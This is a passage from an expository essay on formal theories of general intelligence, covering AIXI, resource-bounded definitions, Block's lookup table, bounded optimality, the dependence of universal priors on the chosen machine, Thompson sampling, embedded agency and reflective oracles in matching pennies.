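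The formula also averages 1/Q, which is different from dividing by the average of Q. Suppose two agents achieve a goal equally well. One always uses 2 units of resources, so its average of 1/Q is 0.5. The other uses 1 unit half the time and 100 units the other half, so its average is 0.505. The second agent ranks higher although it uses about 25 times as many resources overall.

Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating savings in time, memory and energy as separate goals alongside achievement, which avoids both results. One agent then outranks another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Neither the careful agent nor the random one outranks the other, because the careful one achieves more and the random one uses fewer resources. The drawback is that many pairs of agents cannot be ranked.

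### Limited resources and specialisation

People are much less general than AIXI. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that much of human intelligence deals with things that mattered in human evolution, such as vision, movement and social life. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. People can solve other kinds of problem with mathematics or computer programs, but only slowly. Pennachin and Goertzel guess that any general AI with similarly limited resources would also have many specialised abilities, though they call this an open question.

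Levin search shows why their guess is plausible. In the earlier example, it takes about a billion steps to solve a problem that a 20-bit program can solve in 1,000. A designer who expects many problems of this kind could reserve half the computer's time for that program. The search would then solve them in at most 2,000 steps, and every other problem would take no more than twice as long as before. If a thousand specialised programs shared the reserved half equally, each would need two million steps. That is still about 500 times faster than the original search, though a mind with unlimited time would gain nothing from the speedup.

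In this example the general search remains alongside the specialised programs. Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that every real general intelligence will similarly mix general principles, such as Solomonoff's method of prediction, with structures that reflect the particular tasks and environments for which it developed.

Goertzel separately measures how widely an agent's abilities are spread, which he calls intellectual breadth. It is the entropy of the agent's efficiency across situations. An agent that is equally efficient in eight equally important situations has a breadth of 3 bits, and an agent that can cope with only one has a breadth of 0. Because the measure does not depend on the overall level of efficiency, an agent that does equally badly at everything counts as broad.

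### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would talk like an intelligent person without thinking. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the user's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

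The list would be finite but extremely long. With 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30^10,000 texts of 10,000 characters, or about 10^14,771. Most are gibberish, and the machine needs only the sensible ones. Block assumes that a conversation has 100 sentences, with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each, which makes 10^1,500 conversations. He also describes a smaller machine that stores one reply to each thing the user might type. If the user types half of the 10,000 characters and may type anything, the machine still needs about 4 × 10^7,385 branches. Lloyd estimated that the universe has about 10^90 bits of memory available.

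Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He compares the machine to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking White against one and Black against the other. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without understanding chess. Anyone who discovered the trick would stop thinking of him as a genius, even though his moves would be the same.

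*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this conclusion. It argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Limits on resources offer another way to exclude the table. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. One could therefore define intelligence as responding sensibly without such an explosion. Block replies that this concedes the argument, because the definition refers to what happens inside the system. He then asks whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it. People may not meet the stricter requirement, since human thinking may also work only on problems that are small enough. A table might meet the weaker one in a short test,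 perhaps with a small vocabulary and a few tricks to save memory.

A fixed limit is harder to get around. If the system may use only as much memory as a human brain, a complete table for an hour of ordinary conversation would be more than a thousand powers of ten too large. The limit has to include memory because the table is very fast. The version with branches could follow a conversation in about one step per character. Schaul and colleagues limit only time in their test, so a table built for the test could do well on it.

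Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and uses the results to control a robot. The amount of calculation grows steadily with the length of the conversation, so there is no combinatorial explosion, but Block thinks this machine would not be intelligent either. This case is less clear than the lookup table, because the calculation would reproduce every physical step of the person's thinking and nobody would have written the answers in advance. Block admits that it needs more discussion.

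The table does show why resource limits matter when people judge intelligence from behaviour. If a machine with the memory of a brain can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, it can't have stored all the answers. It must be working them out from something much shorter, such as general knowledge and rules. If its memory were unlimited, we couldn't infer this, because it could have stored them all. Limits on resources therefore make good behaviour better evidence of intelligence, but this doesn't show that intelligence consists in working within them.

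### Whether the same doubt applies to AIXI

Block's reason for calling the table unintelligent does not apply to AIXI. He allows that people could build an intelligent machine by giving it general methods of learning and problem-solving, and says its intelligence would then be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own and not their parents'. AIXI has general methods of learning and planning. In the two-lever example, nobody tells it which lever to pull after a payment of 3.

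AIXI can still be criticized for doing everything by brute force. Pennachin and Goertzel write that, on Wang's definition, AIXI and AIXItl "only emulate intelligence" through a simple and extremely wasteful search. Block says that his table lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and suggests that richness may be related to abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, but he doesn't define it further. AIXI probably has this richness if having such principles is enough, but not if an intelligent system must also be selective about what it considers.

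AIXI is a policy, and for an agent with a lifetime of twenty steps, a policy is a finite table. A machine that looked up each action in that table would act exactly like an AIXI that calculated its actions as it went along, and it would get the same score. But it would not learn anything while it ran, because whoever filled in the table would already have calculated AIXI's response to every possible history. AIXI's formula specifies the best actions, and both machines satisfy it. People who think that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour therefore need more than the formula to decide whether a particular AIXI is intelligent.

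### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that includes the machine. They called it bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, and let E be the class of environments in which it has to act, with a weight for each. Let V(M, p, E) be the average reward that M earns when it runs program p in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

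p* = arg max(p) V(M, p, E), taken over all programs p that can run on M.

AIXI is defined by maximising over policies, including those no machine could carry out. Russell and Subramanian instead maximise over programs for a particular machine. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so even a perfect answer loses value if it comes too late. If the machine's memory limits the length of its programs, there are finitely many of them, so a best one always exists. A bounded agent can therefore have a best program for pressing a button as late as possible, a goal for which an unlimited agent has no best policy.

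Suppose a delivery robot has to visit 15 addresses on a straight road, one at each kilometre mark. It starts at zero, does not have to return, and must choose a route within a minute. The ideal method is to compare every possible order. There are about 1.3 trillion orders, so checking a million a second would take 15 days.

An obvious way to scale the ideal down is to stop the search after a minute and take the best route so far. In that time the robot can check 60 million orders. If it goes through them in alphabetical order, all 60 million begin with the same three addresses, because 479 million orders share any given beginning of that length. If those three happen to be at kilometres 14, 1 and 15, the robot will travel at least

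14 + 13 + 14 + 13 = 54 km.

A crude rule does much better. If the robot always goes to the nearest address it has not yet visited, it looks at only 120 distances, and its 15 km route is the shortest possible.

The crude rule can also fail. With three addresses, 10 km east, 35 km east and 11 km west of the start, it sends the robot 10 km east, then 21 km west, then 46 km east, a total of 77 km. Going west first takes 57 km. A complete search would find this shorter route at once, since there are only six orders to compare. So a program that searches completely when there are 11 addresses or fewer, and otherwise sends the robot to the nearest one, would be better than either method alone. On a machine a thousand times faster, it should search completely for up to 13 addresses.

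The definition of p* does not provide a way to find it. If M can hold programs of up to 1,000 bits, a designer who tried them all would face about 2^1,000 candidates, much as AIXItl would, so the shortage of computing power moves from the agent to the designer. Any small change to the machine can also change which program is best. In response, Russell and Subramanian introduced a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine for all sufficiently hard problems. The factor k has to stay the same as the problems get harder, but it can be very large, so Hutter's warning about ignoring constant factors applies here too.

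Bounded optimality alone does not measure intelligence. A soda dispenser with two internal states may run the best possible program for its hardware and its job, but nobody would call it intelligent. Comparing a dispenser with a person requires a measure of how much each can do, which Legg and Hutter's score is meant to provide.

### Recent comparisons of definitions

Researchers still disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should mention resources. In *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, an overview of the field, Bennett (2025) compares several definitions, including human-level performance, the ability to acquire new skills, and Legg and Hutter's score. He sides with Wang and treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, considering the body, the environment and the goals together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every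 task the other can, and some more. As with Goertzel's separate goals, many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way, because each may be able to complete a task that the other cannot.

For Bennett, adaptability includes both how quickly a system learns and how much energy it needs. He illustrates the first with two people who watch the same three demonstrations of how to repair a table. Both can then repair tables, but the one who learns more from each example can also repair something the other can't, such as a chair. He thinks the two main bottlenecks in current AI are that it needs too many examples and too much energy.

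AIXI can waste energy and computation but not data, and no agent makes better use of its observations on average over all computable environments. A definition of intelligence that required only the efficient use of data would therefore rank AIXI first. Only a requirement to save time, memory or energy excludes it. Bennett nevertheless denies that AIXI is an upper limit, mainly because AIXI's ranking depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

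In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) looks for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems. Chen applies the same four tests that Wang took from Carnap to six ideas of intelligence: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting well. Chen finds prediction the most promising but thinks it fails to explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour, and therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions.

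Chen's two abilities closely match the two theories from which Hutter built AIXI, one of prediction and one of decision, and his short definition does not mention time or memory. Wang used the same tests and reached nearly the opposite result. He had acknowledged that this could happen because the tests can conflict and researchers weight them differently.

### Separate questions about performance and efficiency

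Defenders of AIXI can accept most of the case for studying resources. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as separate from intelligence, and Pennachin and Goertzel also keep both concepts. On this view, a theory of the upper limit describes the best possible performance, and a theory of efficiency describes how close an agent can come to it with given resources.

The delivery robot shows why someone might want both. The shortest route for the three addresses is 57 km, whatever method is used to find it. The crude rule produces a route of 77 km, and only comparing it with the shortest route shows that 20 km of this was unnecessary. But a designer also has to know that the rule takes almost no time and that a complete search becomes too slow beyond 11 addresses, and neither fact can be worked out from the length of the shortest route.

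The comparison with AIXI is less useful in practice because nobody can calculate AIXI's score, so nobody can measure how far below it a real system falls. Wang would add that knowing the limit doesn't help anyone build a system if the best designs for scarce resources look nothing like the ideal.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "intelligence" means. As Chen recounts, Carnap found that people who argued about the definition of probability were often discussing different things. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that both concepts were legitimate and that no broader one covered them. "Intelligence" could similarly refer both to how well an agent achieves its goals and to how well it uses the resources it has. That would settle whether AIXI deserves to be called intelligent, but whether designers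 should try to approximate it would still depend on whether Wang is right that systems with limited resources need not become more like unlimited ones as they grow.

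## Whether there is one best mind

Measuring a real system against AIXI requires first choosing a version of AIXI. Hutter's formula weights each possible environment by the length of its shortest program, which depends on the universal Turing machine that runs the program. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal prior, AIXI and intelligence score, and the theory has no rule for choosing among them. An agent that only predicts can largely ignore the choice because data eventually correct poor initial assumptions, but an agent that acts may never collect the data needed to correct them.

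### Simplicity depends on the machine

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the problem with a row of ten zeros. In the programming language Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, and one that prints ten zeros followed by endless ones takes several more. A predictor that measures program length in Python will therefore predict another zero. But someone could design a language with a basic instruction for "ten zeros, then ones", and in that language endless zeros would need the longer program.

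Neth calls machines of this kind "gruesome", after a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The first rule seems simpler to people who have a basic word for green, but it would be the more complicated one to someone whose basic word was "grue".

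For prediction, a theorem limits how much harm a bad choice of universal machine can do. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads an interpreter, a fixed program that translates them. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, switching machines makes no program more than 1,000 bits longer. Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error grows by about 0.35 for each extra bit, so the switch raises the limit by at most 347, however long the predictor runs. A predictor with a gruesome machine may expect a one after ten zeros, but when it sees another zero it discards the programs that predicted a one.

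Two predictors that start from different universal machines and see the same data will almost certainly come to agree about all future data. Neth accepts this as a partial defence of Solomonoff's method, but it does not help in the short run. After any number of green emeralds, there is still some universal machine whose predictor will predict that the next one is probably blue.

### Neth's dilemma

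No program can compute Solomonoff's priors exactly, so anyone who uses his method has to approximate them, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that these approximations lose the guarantee of agreement.

The argument relies on a result that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can produce a sequence whose pattern the predictor never learns. The sequence starts with 0, and each later bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The program can compute each of these bits by running the predictor on the earlier ones. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the sequence as a whole a probability of zero.

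Two approximations can fail on different sequences. In Neth's example, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and Putnam's recipe then produces endless zeros. Another predictor gives endless zeros a probability of 1 from the start. After a million zeros, the first predictor still gives the next zero a probability of one half.

Supporters of Solomonoff's method must therefore choose between the exact priors, which converge but which nobody can use, and approximations, which may disagree forever. They could accept only approximations that fail on the same sequences, but this would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff designed his prior to avoid.

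How much this matters in practice depends on the approximations. If both approximations give some weight to every program up to a large length and running time, both will learn any sequence that such a program prints. They could then disagree forever only about a world that no such program describes.

### How acting removes the protection

Unlike a predictor, an agent never sees what a different choice would have brought. In the two-lever example, the left lever always pays 1, and the right lever pays 0 in environment A and 3 in environment B. Suppose that on some universal machine B has a weight of only 0.01. An agent with n steps to live earns n by always pulling left. If it tries the right lever first and then keeps to the better one, it earns n − 1 in A and 3n in B, for an average of

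0.99 × (n − 1) + 0.01 × 3n = 1.02n − 0.99.

This is more than n only if n is at least 50. An agent with fewer than 50 steps to live never tries the right lever. Because the left lever pays 1 in both environments, nothing the agent sees changes the weight of B. If it lives for 49 steps in B, it predicts every reward correctly and earns 49 instead of a possible 147.

In general, the agent explores only if its lifetime in steps is more than half the odds against B, which here are 99 to 1. Each extra bit in B's program doubles those odds. If B's program is 20 bits longer than A's, the agent's lifetime must be more than 524,288 steps for exploring to be worthwhile. For a predictor, 20 extra bits add only about 7 to the limit on its total squared error, while the agent could lose 2 units of reward at every step for half a million steps.

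Extra computing power does not help, because the agent already calculates perfectly. Its prior makes exploring look worse than not exploring, so it never gets the evidence that would change this.

### Dogmatic and indifferent priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, one can construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows it.

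They first define a punishing environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior predicts as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, about 99 per cent of the total weight is on the punishing environment. The new prior still counts as universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

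While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so their shares never change. If the best possible future is worth 1, a deviation is worth at most

ε / (1 + ε) ≈ 0.0099,

because it earns nothing in the punishing environment. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy for as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3, less than it would earn by guessing at random.

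Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. It acts as if a fair coin decided before each step whether to swap the levers' wires. Each action then has the same expected result, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Every program on the machine that defines this prior must be longer than the agent's lifetime in steps, and they consider such a machine unnatural. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents the finite variant AIXItl from taking any action.

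Some agents are safe from dogmatic priors. An agent that cares only about the next reward will predict well, because the threat of losing later rewards cannot deter it. Agents also learn to act optimally if they can always return to any situation, can observe which situation they are in, and look further ahead as time passes. But these conditions restrict the agent's goals or its world, and AIXI was meant to work without such restrictions.

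### The effect on AIXI's claims to be best

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy beats it in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival beats a given policy in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. One can define a second environment that replays this history, gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the given policy's action, and gives 0 forever to any other agent. The rival does worse in this second environment, which is computable because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

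Always pulling the right lever was not Pareto optimal in the earlier table of two lever worlds. It becomes Pareto optimal when all computable worlds are included, because some of them punish any agent that touches the left lever. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that does nothing.

The intelligence score ranks agents, but the ranking depends on which universal Turing machine is used to weight the environments. AIXI comes first only if the test and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when the test uses another machine. They also leave AIXI unchanged and give nearly all the test's weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. With a suitable machine, even a policy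 of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

Hibbard had already found this weakness in the score in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). Legg and Hutter had suggested that any universal machine would do, but warned that the choice could affect how agents compare. Hibbard proved that for any environment, some universal machine gives that environment half of the weight. The machine runs the chosen environment when its program is the single digit 1, and runs anything else only when the program begins with a row of zeros. If the row has eleven zeros, all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048.

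An agent's intelligence is then little more than half its score at one task. If the task were chess, Deep Blue would rank near the top for intelligence, although Legg and Hutter expected it to rank very low. Hibbard concluded that the intelligence measure must restrict which machines are allowed.

### Bennett's argument that the ranking is subjective

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) sees Leike and Hutter's result as a sign of a wider mistake in how people think about AI. He describes a program f₁, an interpreter f₂ that turns the program into behaviour, and a world f₃ in which the behaviour succeeds or fails. Performance is f₃(f₂(f₁)). The same program behaves differently under a different interpreter, so nobody can rank f₁ alone, and any claim that one piece of software is the most intelligent is subjective. He calls the mistake "computational dualism"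 because it treats software as a mind separate from its hardware body, much as Descartes separated the mental from the physical.

The comparison is loose, and Bennett admits this about his notation. In AIXI's definition, the universal machine sets the weights of the hypotheses, and it need not be the hardware that runs the agent. Two computers with entirely different designs could use the same prior and choose the same actions. Leike and Hutter's theorems therefore support the claim that the ranking is relative, but they are weaker evidence that separating software from hardware is the cause.

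Bennett's alternative describes an agent's behaviour as part of the environment and replaces simplicity with "weakness", meaning that a rule should be no more specific than necessary. Suppose a new doorman has watched ten guests enter, all with tickets and red coats. "Admit people with tickets" and "admit people with tickets and red coats" both fit what he saw. The rule about tickets alone allows more cases, so it is weaker, and Bennett's method selects it. He proves that no other criterion lets an agent learn from fewer examples, given a fixed vocabulary for describing situations and equal probabilities for all tasks. His approach doesn't need a universal machine, but someone still has to choose the vocabulary. Treating all tasks as equally likely is also a choice, which Bennett defends on the grounds that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another.

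### Agents that explore more

Another response is to change the agent so that a bad prior cannot mislead it forever. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933. The agent picks one environment at random, with probability equal to that environment's current weight. It acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about. Then it updates the weights and picks again.

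With a weight of 0.01 on B, a Thompson sampler that picks again after every pull has a 1 per cent chance of trying the right lever each time. It takes 100 pulls on average to try that lever, and has about a 95 per cent chance of trying it within 300. One pull of the right lever shows which environment is real. The prior affects how long the agent takes to find this out, but can no longer prevent it from doing so if it lives long enough.

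Leike and colleagues proved that the sampler is "asymptotically optimal in mean". In every environment to which the prior gives some weight, the expected difference between the best possible future reward and the sampler's own shrinks towards zero. The sampler may still make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided they become ever less likely. In one example, a route with a higher reward may open at some unknown time. The sampler has to keep checking whether it has opened, and each check loses about the same amount of reward, but the checks become rarer.

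This is one of several meanings of "optimal". The other entries in the table come mostly from Leike and Hutter's review of the proposals.

| Meaning of "optimal" | Result |
|---|---|
| Best in the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimal | Every policy qualifies |
| Highest intelligence score | The winner depends on the universal machine |
| Certain to become and remain nearly optimal | Impossible for a policy that never acts at random |
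| Expected loss shrinks to zero | Thompson sampling achieves it |
| Loss, averaged over all steps so far, shrinks to zero | Another exploring agent, BayesExp, achieves it, but AIXI does not |

These long-run standards have a serious defect. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal from then on, because no action is better than any other. To meet the standards, an agent also has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain something valuable. BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. To prove that the sampler's average loss per step shrinks to zero, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which rules out the "heaven" and "hell" environments.

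Thompson sampling can also do much worse than AIXI on average. One example has 1,000 equally likely environments and 1,001 levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.999. In each environment, a different one of the other levers gives 1 and the remaining 999 give 0. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first lever and loses a total of 1 compared with perfect play. The sampler tries the other levers until it finds the one that gives 1, and loses about 500. So an agent that is guaranteed to overcome a bad prior may lose a lot of reward when the prior is good, and neither kind of agent is best in every sense.

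### The search for a natural machine

The machines behind the bad priors look contrived, so a definition of a "natural" machine might exclude them. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find such a definition. He supposed that universal machines simulate one another, with shorter interpreters making simulation more likely, and looked for probabilities that would stay the same as the simulations continued. Machines that many others can simulate easily would have counted as natural, but no such stable set of probabilities exists.

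Researchers could instead require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but choosing the reference machine would then raise the same problem. The length limit would also have to be strict, because a machine with a dogmatic prior needs only about 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs if ε is 0.01, and about 10 if ε is 0.001. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the policy that the prior enforces, so a length limit excludes complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones such as doing nothing.

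Hibbard tried to avoid the problem by modeling environments as machines with a limited number of internal states, like the soda dispenser, instead of as Turing machines. He gave equal weight to all machines of the same size. But he proved that if the environments never return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 in a certain situation, there is another that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical, and the agent cannot tell from its past which one it is in. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores one half, whether it learns carefully or acts at random.

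Hibbard thinks the physical universe meets this condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating a state exactly. A measure therefore has to favour environments whose past helps predict their future. He proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating the score, and arithmetic makes the environments more like the physical world, where similar situations often have similar results. Someone still has to choose the language and the limits. Hibbard accepts that any definition of intelligence depends on intuitions people form by using their minds in the physical world.

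Genewein and colleagues note that researchers often consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it.

Data can help an acting agent if they include the results of actions it would not have tried. One record of somebody else pulling the right lever would be enough for an agent to learn whether it is in A or B. But such records exist only for actions somebody has tried, and the agent's behavior then depends partly on which sources are chosen as "interesting", as it depended before on the choice of machine.

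### Probability that is missing from the prior

Even with the universal machine fixed, the ideal agent depends on how one interprets a gap in AIXI's probabilities. Some of the environments that AIXI considers stop producing observations, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter examine what the missing probability could mean.

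The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. Some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions, and the agent does not know what will happen if one of them is right. Its beliefs then form a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. To choose an action, the agent can assume the worst distribution in the set. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this worst case with the Choquet integral.

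Their "perilous" environment offers two actions. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but half of the probability goes missing each time the agent takes it. Rewards at the first step count for 1/2, at the second for 1/4, and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If missing probability means death, an agent that always takes action 2 has only half a chance of collecting its first reward, a quarter of a chance of collecting the second, and so on. Its total is

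1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3,

so the safe action is better. If missing probability means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest reward that the environment could give. In this environment that is 1, because 0 is not among the possible rewards. Action 2 then pays at least 1 in every case and sometimes 2, for a total of 4/3, and the agent prefers it. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst case would be the same as death and the two readings would agree.

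The death reading also makes the zero point of the reward scale matter. If every reward is negative, an agent that expects zero reward after death does best by dying as soon as possible.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death. The ignorance reading has the technical advantage that a program can approximate the value of a policy from below in more cases. But they say that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Solomonoff ignored programs that make no prediction and rescaled the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. On that reading, action 2 always gives a reward of 2, and its total value is 2. The same action in the same environment therefore has a value of 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on the reading, and the ideal agent avoids it only on the death reading.

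## Whether an unlimited mind can reason about a world that contains it

AIXI plans as though it were outside the world and nothing in it could change how it chooses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A real machine is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the environment it reasons about, and events there can damage its hardware.

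### The boundary between agent and world

AIXI's hypotheses predict what follows its actions, but not the actions themselves. Its formula assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every future step, whatever happens.

The usual illustration is a machine that can drop an anvil on its own hardware. A bystander can see that the machine would then stop choosing actions, but none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a change in how AIXI itself chooses. The closest hypothesis is a program whose rewards stop once the anvil lands. AIXI gives that program some weight, and might give it more after watching anvils crush other machines. It cannot learn from its own accidents, because the first one would destroy it.

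The substitute works less well if the damage is partial. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and ten pulls remain. Someone offers the machine a reward of 5 to let an anvil hit it, which will make it choose the worse lever from then on. AIXI's closest description of this is a world in which the anvil swaps the levers' wires. It would plan to correct for the swap and expect 5 + 10 = 15, rather than the 10 it would get by refusing, so it would accept. It would receive only 5, because the anvil damages the part that was supposed to make the correction.

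More computing power would not change this decision, because the hypotheses leave out the relevant fact.

The same boundary causes trouble when the world contains another agent as powerful as AIXI. AIXI considers only computable environments, and no program can compute AIXI, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI or an equal. If two AIXIs share a world, Solomonoff's limit on prediction error therefore no longer applies, and they may never learn to predict each other. Letting the hypotheses use a device that solves the halting problem generally wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the agent would then need a stronger device than its hypotheses can use.

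### Two players who know each other's programs

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use a game called matching pennies to show the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second does if they differ. Both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code.

If the first player runs the second player's program to see what it will choose, that program begins by running the first player's program, which begins by running the second player's, and so on, so neither ever chooses. A faster computer only goes through more layers in the same time. Programmers know how to write two programs that each contain the other's text, so the exchange of source code is not the obstacle.

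Suppose the players could predict each other without running anything. Each program is deterministic, so the first player's choice is fixed. If it plays heads, the second player foresees this and plays tails. The first player foresees that and also plays tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming the first player plays tails leads to a similar contradiction. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help if both players use it.

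Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players choose at random. If both play heads with a probability of one half, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But classical game theory needs a list of the players, separate from the description of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues object that players are physical objects like rocks and clouds, and they wanted a theory in which an agent's opponent is an ordinary part of its environment.

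### An oracle that may answer at random

Their solution is an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, which answers questions of one form: is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p? M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose at random.

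The last rule prevents paradoxes. A machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the machine would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering "no" would also be wrong, because the machine would always output 1. If the oracle answered "yes" 40 per cent of the time, the machine would output 1 with a probability of 0.6, and the first rule would require "yes" every time. The oracle must therefore answer "yes" with a probability of exactly one half. The machine then outputs 1 with the same probability, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

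In matching pennies, let p be the probability that the first player plays heads and q the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2 = (q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q,

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. It plays heads if the answer is "yes" and tails if it is "no". The second player wants the choices to differ, so the machine it asks about outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

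If q is more than one half, the oracle must answer "yes" to the first player, so p is 1. The second player's machine then never outputs 1, so the oracle answers "no" to that player, who always plays tails. This makes q equal to 0, which contradicts the assumption. If q is less than one half, the same steps give p = 0 and then q = 1, another contradiction. So q must be one half, and by the same reasoning so must p. Each player's program asks the oracle one question and always finishes, which avoids the endless simulation.

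Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game is produced by some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and avoid a crash only if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle makes both keep left, and another makes both keep right. The theory gives no reason to prefer either oracle, and it assumes that all the agents consult the same one.

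### The grain of truth problem

A single game of matching pennies involves no learning. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly and revise their beliefs about each other. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player responds optimally to its beliefs and those beliefs give some weight to the strategies the others actually use. They called this weight a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players use.

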